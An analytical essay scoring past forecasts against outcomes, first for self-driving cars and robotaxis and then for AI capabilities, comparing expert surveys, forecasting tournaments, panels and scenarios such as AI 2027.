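Two forecasts from Underwood's panel each appear twice because the panel described a privately owned Level 4 car, which a robotaxi only partly matches. Nobody sells such a car, so the city forecast has already missed its date. If a robotaxi counts, the forecast date was five years too late. Matching the Phoenix robotaxis to the panel's Level 5 forecast, for 2029 or later, would make that date at least nine years too late, an error of −9 or lower.

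The panel expected automated cars to handle freeways in 2020 and some city streets in 2025. If robotaxis count, this happened in the opposite order, with Waymo opening on city streets in 2020 and offering the public freeway rides in 2025. The freeway forecast was five years too early and the city-street forecast five years too late, so the average timing error is zero. That average hides errors that would have mattered to a highway agency that prepared for automated freeway traffic first.

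It is no easier to say when the technology became capable. Agrawal and colleagues record that Google gave a first driverless ride in Austin in 2015. If one successful trip is enough to show that the technology works, Renault-Nissan's forecast was ten years too late instead of five.

The consensus ranges give little evidence of good calibration. The middle half of the panel's answers on shuttles in pedestrian zones spanned two years, around 2018. Small manufacturers were selling such shuttles by then, but usually with an attendant on board. WeRide says its bus at Zurich Airport, which now runs without an attendant, is among the first in Europe to do so. The range was therefore right only if shuttles with attendants count. The panel was more cautious about full automation, giving a ten-year range that can't be scored yet. Truck platoons, also forecast for 2020, are still not an ordinary commercial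 product.

Level 3 cars have already missed the fast and baseline dates in the later European scenarios for reaching 1% of new registrations. That share would be more than 100,000 cars a year, and the few Level 3 models on sale were expensive saloons that sell in much smaller numbers. The slow date of 2030 is still possible.

### Whether any timeline had been met by 2022

Agrawal and colleagues concluded in 2022 that no group had met any of its timelines for mass deployment. That is correct, but it was too early to judge most of the forecasts they collected. Of the 26 market-share forecasts, only three had a forecast period that began in 2022 or earlier. One of those, from 1991, predicted that most vehicles would be automated at some point between 2011 and 2035.

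The company forecasts offer a better test because more of them were due. By my count of the entries in the review's list, 

Of the 36 forecasts, 23 are marked as not having come true by September 2022. Another 12 were not yet due. The remaining one, a 2017 forecast from Renault-Nissan and Microsoft of self-driving taxis by 2020, was past due but unmarked.

The verdict is doubtful when Agrawal and colleagues extend it from mass deployment to any deployment. They acknowledge "limited public testing and launches", and their reference list includes Waymo's announcement of its Phoenix opening. The Phoenix service opened in time to fulfil Ford's 2015 forecast of self-driving cars in defined areas. They mark that forecast as missed, presumably because they class it under private vehicles.

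The stricter reading is defensible, because most people who heard a car company promise self-driving cars would have imagined buying one, and a transport planner in Ohio gained nothing from a taxi service in part of Arizona. But a scorer who adopts that reading is treating the forecast as one about private sales, and should not describe it as a forecast of the first service. At least one timeline had been met by 2022 if a limited robotaxi service counts, but none had if only cars on general sale or a sizeable share of traffic count, and none has since for Level 4.

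Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 forecast is another borderline case. The review lists it as unrealised in September 2022, although German buyers had been able to order the system since May. The review covers American and worldwide forecasts, so it may not have counted a launch in Germany. When a forecast doesn't name a country, its score can depend on which countries are counted.

### Panels against companies, tournaments and individuals

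Underwood's panel predicted the arrival of Level 4 cars for private sale more accurately than Tesla or Google did. Its date for city driving is at least one year too early, compared with at least eight years for Tesla's 2016 promise and ten for Google's. This ranking can't change, because all three forecasts are for roughly the same event and the panel named the latest year. If the first such car goes on sale in 2035, the panel's date will have been ten years too early and Google's nineteen.

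Ford's forecast date for the first robotaxi service was exact, Google's was four years too early and the panel's was five years too late. The panel was therefore not better at timing in general. It named later dates than most companies, which made it more accurate only on the question where progress was slow.

The difference is similarly small in the wider literature, where Agrawal and colleagues found a median lead time of six years in published research and four in company statements. Two extra years make little difference when forecasts were wrong by five or ten. Too few of the published forecasts used repeated rounds to show what the rounds added.

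Companies have been too optimistic about their own plans even a few months ahead. In February 2026, Waymo said that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year. Hong counted 15 cities at the end of October, which means Waymo had added about nine in the United States, and Stumpf reports that London and Tokyo were still at the testing stage. A company controls its own launches and knows its own technology, so such a miss is hard to blame on a lack of information.

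Two forecasters did better when they forecast again later. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, predicted in 2014 that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2019. In 2019, according to Agrawal and colleagues, he predicted potentially thousands on the road by 2024, although the headline of the article they cite has "hundreds". Waymo had about 700 cars at the end of 2024, so "hundreds" was right. The researcher who lost the bets on ten cities improved even more. In 2023, his median date for reaching ten of the 50 largest US cities was around the start of 2026. Waymo reached ten between February and August 2026, if services that were still admitting people gradually count. It was in eleven cities by 20 August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

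These second forecasts had shorter horizons and could draw on several more years of news, so it would be unfair to compare them with those of a 2014 panel. A fair comparison would need new forecasts from the same panel in 2019 or 2023, which it did not make. The panels can't be fairly compared with the Wharton tournaments either, because the tournaments had much shorter horizons and no panel gave probabilities for the same events. No panel gave a date for ten cities. The evidence supports only the narrow claim that one panel was less over-optimistic than most carmakers about the cars people can buy.

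### One error repeated many times

The 23 missed company forecasts are weaker evidence that experts can't forecast technology than they appear, because they are not independent tests. Thirteen of them concern private vehicles, and most of those failed because nobody could build a car that drove itself safely wherever its owner might take it, at a price the owner would pay. If one carmaker had managed this in 2020, many of the misses would have become hits or near misses.

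The forecasters also drew on each other's dates, so more of these forecasts would add little new information. It is more accurate to count one large shared error about private cars and some smaller errors by particular companies.

Forecasters may have misjudged how automation would develop as well as how fast. Many expected cars to move up the SAE levels in order, with owners buying a little more automation each time. Agrawal and colleagues cite research suggesting that the levels themselves can encourage this expectation. Waymo instead went straight to Level 4 and limited where its cars could drive. Success with taxis didn't quickly produce a car for sale, because private owners can't easily choose their streets, maintain the sensors, call on remote staff or spread the vehicle's cost over many rides a day, as a taxi company can.

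This also limits what we can learn from the case about other technologies. A single shared mistake might recur whenever experts forecast a product that has to work almost everywhere, or it might be specific to driving, and we can't tell which from more forecasts about the same cars.

### What held deployment back

Rare driving situations were the most persistent technical problem. A car can handle ordinary traffic for thousands of miles and then meet a flooded road or a police officer waving it through a red light. Waymo's cars in California still needed remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard, or about once every 206 miles. At that rate, a private car driven 12,000 miles would need help nearly 60 times a year, and its maker would have to employ people to provide it. Waymo also halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026, then restored it gradually.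 Underwood's panel evidently knew that driving everywhere would be hard, since its range for full automation spanned ten years. Its narrow range for shuttles suggests that it expected much less trouble in small areas.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a video on a phone. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. It sold the self-driving division to Aurora in 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand for rides and the company needed to save money. The crash contributed to Uber's delay, but its effect is hard to separate from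 that of cost-cutting.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and regulators accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise then took its robotaxis off the road nationwide. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024. Cruise had been expanding into several cities, so its closure probably delayed the date by which ten cities had a robotaxi service.

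Underwood's 2014 survey covered safety and legal liability, so the panel had foreseen the general risk. But a single date or a single "most likely" scenario like Underwood's gives panellists no way to record, say, a one-in-five chance that a crash will put a leading company out of business. Asking for the probability of such setbacks would have been more useful than adding safety to a list of concerns.

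Forecasters named regulation more clearly than any other obstacle. Agrawal and colleagues report that many people in the industry already saw it as the largest barrier in 2016. They reached much the same view, noting that only 19 states had passed testing laws by July 2022. In San Diego, a permit determined the launch date. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, reported the final approval on 21 August, and Waymo began admitting passengers less than two weeks later. Regulation explains less about the country as a whole. Arizona had welcomed driverless cars for years, yet Waymo didn't deploy them in large numbers in Phoenix in 2020, and other permissive states didn't get services until much later. If permission had been the main constraint, deployment in these states should have been much faster.

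Cost per vehicle probably explains more of that gap. Agrawal and colleagues cite research from 2019 and 2020 on the high cost of the technology, insurance and maintenance, but many of the best-known forecasts predate that research. Costs have since fallen. Pony.ai cut the cost of parts for its seventh-generation driving kit by 70%, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026), and each car now earns enough to cover its running costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The company's insurance premium per car fell by 19% at renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a driver. Waymo is adding a cheaper van, the Ojai, but ChinaTechNews counted only about 300 in August.

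The operators still lose money overall. Pony.ai's income from its cars doesn't yet cover research or expansion into new cities. WeRide spent 1.45 times its revenue on research and development in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million. Empty driving adds to the expense. Nearly 48% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was positioning cars for new areas. If weak demand is the main cause, building cars faster won't bring the 10% share much closer.

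Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s also overestimated how much automated driving would depend on specially equipped highways, which governments would have needed many years to fund and build. Waymo put most of the technology in the car and used existing streets. A panel that added ten years to its forecast for road construction would have correctly expected a delay but misidentified the cause.

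## AI expert surveys and tournaments checked against events

Forecasters expected driverless cars for private buyers much too soon, but they have more often underestimated how quickly AI models would improve. Most of these AI forecasts are less than ten years old, and few came from surveys with repeated rounds. Still, enough of them can now be checked to compare surveys that people answered once and alone with a large tournament in which participants argued for months.

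### The 2016 survey's 32 milestones

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The survey had a single round, and one version of the question asked for the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The survey therefore covered technical capability, not products or their use.

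Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been publicly met by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the experts' probabilities. AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 in one version of Levermore's post and 0.19 in another. In the version with 0.21, making every forecast 1.5 times slower would have worsened the score to 0.27, and making every forecast 1.5 times faster would have worsened it to 0.29, so the experts' general sense of speed was about right. But 0.21 is not an impressive score, because someone who knew only that ten of the milestones would happen, and gave every milestone a 31% chance, would have scored the same. Levermore's method made the experts look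 slightly worse than they were, because it rounded most probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given.

Many more of the forecasts are now due, since the experts' even-chance date was 2026 or earlier for 28 of the 32 milestones. Interpolating between their three dates suggests they expected 18 or 19 milestones by now. At least two can be added to Levermore's ten. Chatbots can write a high-school essay that would get high marks, which the experts expected in 2023. Several AI systems also got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so AI can presumably match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The experts expected that in 2051 and gave it only a 10% chance by 2031.

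The experts' latest forecast was for AI to prove and generate theorems worthy of a top journal, which they expected in 2066. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, which meets the first half of the milestone. It is less clear whether AI can also come up with theorems worth proving.

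These two mathematical forecasts were about 25 and 40 years too late, but judging the experts by them alone overstates their pessimism. A forecast for 2051 can be scored in 2026 only if the event came early. If laundry folding or some other robotic task takes until 2040, the forecast for it will have been much too early, but nobody can measure that error yet. Without a new audit of the remaining milestones, the 2016 survey shows that experts greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, but it shows no clear bias overall.

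### How the date for human-level AI moved

The same survey included a question about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and again in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, report that the date by which researchers gave such machines an even chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047 in about a year.

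Some of that shift could reflect a change in who answered, because the 2023 survey had far more respondents, but ChatGPT is a more obvious explanation. In Japan's national surveys, by contrast, the forecast dates for repeated topics had mostly moved later.

The wording of the question made a much bigger difference. Grace and colleagues also asked some researchers when every human occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The even-chance date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for every occupation should not be later than the date for every task. Respondents probably imagined lists of separate tasks in one case and whole jobs, with all their responsibilities, in the other.

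Asking for a probability instead of a year also changes the answer. In 2016, the median researcher asked for a year gave human-level AI an even chance within 40 years, but when AI Impacts asked how likely it was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. Analysts make further choices when they turn the answers into a single date, because they have to fit a probability curve to each person's answers and decide how to combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

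A government that uses the date of 2047 should first find out exactly what question the experts were asked, because another wording would have added decades to the answer. Feedback between rounds would not have fixed this, since the panel would have seen only its own answers to one wording.

### One-year forecasts

People have forecast AI much better over a single year. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers, to predict on their own how AI would score on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

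| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

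The forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some respondents had help, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after opening the survey. Still, most respondents expected fast progress, and half thought human-level AI would arrive by 2030. Their results suggest that the underestimates elsewhere were avoidable, at least for forecasts that cover only a year and can extend a recent trend.

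Forecasts were less accurate in two earlier benchmark contests organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters underestimated progress in both the contest that began in 2021 and the follow-up for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) scores her own forecasts for 2026. Cotra now works at METR, an AI evaluation organisation that measures models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In January the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra had forecast 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. By March, a new model had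 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought her forecast was much too low.

That verdict may have been premature. In METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours. METR had by then moved to a new, harder set of tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but 24 hours looks like a slight underestimate rather than a failure.

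Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, checked them in August and found that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast. But AI had not organised a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether it had organised a child's birthday party. Cotra points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

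### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

All these forecasters answered without debating their forecasts with a panel. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best available test of whether such debate improves forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, recruited 169 people for it. About half were experts and half were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. They forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with nearer-term events whose outcomes could be checked.

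The tournament lasted four months and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. They then joined mixed teams, and in the last stage each team saw another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rewards were meant to encourage both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

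This tournament was much closer to an ideal consensus exercise than most national Delphi surveys. Participants had months instead of weeks, read full arguments, and gained nothing by agreeing with the median. Yet *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few of them changed their minds. At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

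The two groups could have failed to converge even if the method was sound. Each may have had good reasons that the other could not check, because no evidence available in 2022 could settle a question about 2100. But four months of argument should have helped more with questions that would be resolved within two or three years.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives figures for domain experts that cover only people forecasting in their own field. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests.

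| Outcome | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The domain experts' forecasts of this had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' had 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Adopting the experts' view would have improved the superforecasters' score only to 0.84, because the error the two groups shared was far larger than their disagreement.

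The domain experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups across all 38 questions in the tournament. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. The experts expected faster progress in every case, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

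Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage, since many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

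### Did discussion help?

The institute's summary does not compare forecasts from before and after the discussion, and the tournament had no control group that spent four months thinking alone. The gain from taking a median is not evidence that discussion helped, because a median also helps when people never interact. The published scores also cannot show whether discussion made people more confident. The superforecasters' final answer of 2.3% is very confident, but they may have given the same answer before the discussion.

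The strongest conclusion is that long discussion, with written reasons and rewards for persuasion, did not prevent a large underestimate of AI progress. The AI Digest respondents did much better on benchmarks without any discussion, but they were forecasting one year ahead and had seen ChatGPT and o3. That timing probably explains more of the difference in accuracy than the method does.

Researchers could test this properly by using the participants' forecasts from each stage to score the same people on the same questions before and after they joined a team. They could separately check whether the probabilities had moved towards 0% or 100%. If the Brier scores stayed the same while the probabilities became more extreme, discussion would have made participants more confident but no more accurate.

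Delphi surveys provide little evidence to fill this gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists five major expert surveys, including the AI Impacts series, all of them questionnaires without Delphi-style feedback. Japan's national Delphi surveys include AI topics, but the audits score these together with hundreds of others and do not compare rounds.

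### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a newer exercise in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations who answer questions about AI every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain many of their answers in writing. Participants fill in questionnaires rather than debate each other, but the institute can ask them the same question again after months of news.

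Its clearest result so far concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated when AI would solve one of them or substantially assist in solving one. The median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

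About a year after the forecasts, in September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. Interpolating between them gives a 50% chance by 2037 or 2038, about 11 years too late. The 2027 forecast could still count as correct if the panel's rules require the Clay Institute to have awarded the prize, because the institute waits at least two years after publication.

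The experts' forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation across the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Following the news more closely did not help either. *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett, August 2026) reported that Claude had made progress on a related question but could not prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. They had already seen Navier–Stokes solved two months earlier.

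The panel has also forecast METR's time horizons, this time at an 80% success rate. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours, the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on 8 May. Most of the forecast increase had therefore happened within 18 days, before the survey closed.

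Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of 2026, four times the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. It would also have passed eight hours in October, a level the median expert had expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. The 80% horizon may not have kept pace with the reported trend, but its growth would have had to slow abruptly for the experts' 2026 forecast to be right.

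The length of the time horizons is less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

The wording of one of the panel's questions led to a reporting error. The experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030. The first report presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability that it would happen. titotal explained the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress may see no chance of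 a majority choosing it. The institute corrected the report but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

### Why the errors differ from those for vehicles

The table sets the main AI forecasts side by side.

| Exercise | Discussion | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | No | About 9 of 32 milestones by 2023 | 10 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | No | Winning the Putnam: even chance by 2051 | Presumably feasible by 2026 |
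| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Four months | Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% and 8.6% | July 2025 |
| AI Digest, 2025 | No | 40% on FrontierMath | 40.7% |
| AI Digest, 2025 | No | 62% on Cybench | 82% |
| Expert panel, 2025 | No | Millennium problem by 2027: 10% | 2026 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | No | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by December | 3.1 hours by May |

Forecasts of AI capability have usually been too cautious, most of all in mathematics, while vehicle forecasts have tended to be too optimistic. The two records agree better when the stages of deployment are compared separately. Most AI forecasts are about when any lab will first get a model to do something. The closest equivalent for vehicles is the first robotaxi service, which Underwood's panel also expected later than it arrived. The worst vehicle forecasts were about private sales and fleet share, which depend on many conditions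 at once. Passing a benchmark takes only one success, and several well-funded labs are trying at the same time.

The climate forecasts fit the same pattern. The participants who underestimated AI's test scores overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would be and how much carbon machines would capture. Both outcomes depend on building and running equipment at scale. General pessimism about technology can't explain both errors.

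The AI forecasts support only limited conclusions. They are no more independent of each other than the carmakers' missed promises were. MATH, the Olympiad, the Putnam and the Riemann hypothesis all depend on the same ability, so a single advance in training models on problems with checkable answers could have made all the forecasts too late. Labs also train their models to do well on such problems.

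AI has progressed less on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasting exercises tend to avoid such tasks because they are hard to score, so the resolved questions probably make forecasters look more pessimistic about AI in general than they were.

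### Questions that remain open

Hardly any long-range AI forecasts have reached their resolution dates. The next large group of questions from the persuasion tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the domain experts at 9%, though only five domain experts answered.

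The newer panel expects AGI much later than the leaders of AI companies do. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the panel's median date is around 2057.

The experts' views have shifted only a little with the news. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The second survey closed in May, before AI had solved either of the Millennium problems.

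In the persuasion tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Epoch AI found something similar in the AI Digest survey, where people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Forecasters' accuracy so far therefore gives little help in choosing between a date of 2030 and one of 2057.

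## AI scenarios and the lag between capability and use

AI scenarios try to describe how AI would reach AGI and what people would do with it in the meantime, which a median date of 2030 or 2057 for AGI doesn't. Some scenarios include dates and quantities, so readers can already compare them with what AI can do, how many people use it and how much it has changed the economy.

### Who wrote the scenarios, and what they commit to

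*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most specific scenario. Its five authors, led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, said their goal was predictive accuracy. They drew on trend extrapolations, tabletop exercises and comments from outside experts. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from the same events.

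The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. By the end of 2026, the leading company has annual revenue of $55 billion, and AI makes its software research 1.9 times as fast. During 2027, its AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically every intellectual task.

The authors did not have to agree on these dates. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 25% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and the rest in later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timeline, expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

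Official exercises have involved more people but made less definite predictions. Britain's Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for its first work on AI in 2030. Its latest edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), combines six critical uncertainties into five scenarios, which range from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses expert views and the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability to describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

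Both organisations describe several plausible futures for a single year, without saying how likely each one is. Experts contributed evidence and opinions, but the organisations' staff wrote the scenarios, so nobody had to reach a consensus. The OECD paper carries a notice that it does not represent the views of the OECD or its member countries.

At least one of these nine scenarios will probably look roughly right by 2030 because together they cover most of what could happen, so a match won't be evidence of foresight. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have widely used its first set, which shows demand for scenarios but not that they led to better plans.

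### How the gradings of AI 2027 have changed

AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, AI 2027, by comparing the progress since publication with the progress it predicted, so a pace of 100% means on schedule. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace of the scenario's measurable predictions at about 65%.

The story placed automated coding about 21 months after publication and superintelligence about 33 months after. At 65% of that pace, they would arrive after about 32 and 51 months, in late 2027 and mid-2029, which are delays of 11 and 18 months. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

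The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined their predictions. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. The authors considered the 75% and 84% less informative because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A mistake in an original graph also affected one result. AI's time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace of the curve the authors published, but at 104% of the pace of the curve they had intended.

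Some predictions were close. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. In the story, OpenBrain led its rivals by three to nine months, but the authors thought the real lead was two months at most.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the grading, raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in a note they added in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%. It also listed clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects, leading American companies were less secure than the scenario assumed, and public attention to AI, as measured by a survey, had not changed.

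Outsiders have graded the scenario too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, accepts the 70–90% range and considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. AI 2027's forecast for the largest AI company in September 2026 was $38 billion in annual revenue, while Anthropic's annual revenue was around $65 billion. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* sorts predictions into six categories, from "Confirmed" to "Not Yet Testable", rather than giving a single score.

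In a comment on an outside assessment at Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that AI's contribution to research speed had scored only 17% mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of its starting level. Panels that grade themselves should hold their starting figures constant as well as their forecasts.

The time horizon forecast for the end of 2026 will probably prove too high, at least for public models. On the central path, AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 120 hours, or three working weeks. The METR trend described earlier would give about 14 hours by then. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 120 hours about 11 months late. The companies' internal models may be further ahead.

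### The authors' moving dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. Part of that apparent delay came from comparing the most likely year with a later median. Kokotajlo pointed out that the team's forecasts had been later than 2027 from the start. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier.

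| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Eli Lifland's median: 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median: 2029; Lifland's: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

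The table understates the latest change because its milestones differ. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, could replace a team of the world's best human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this harder milestone in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

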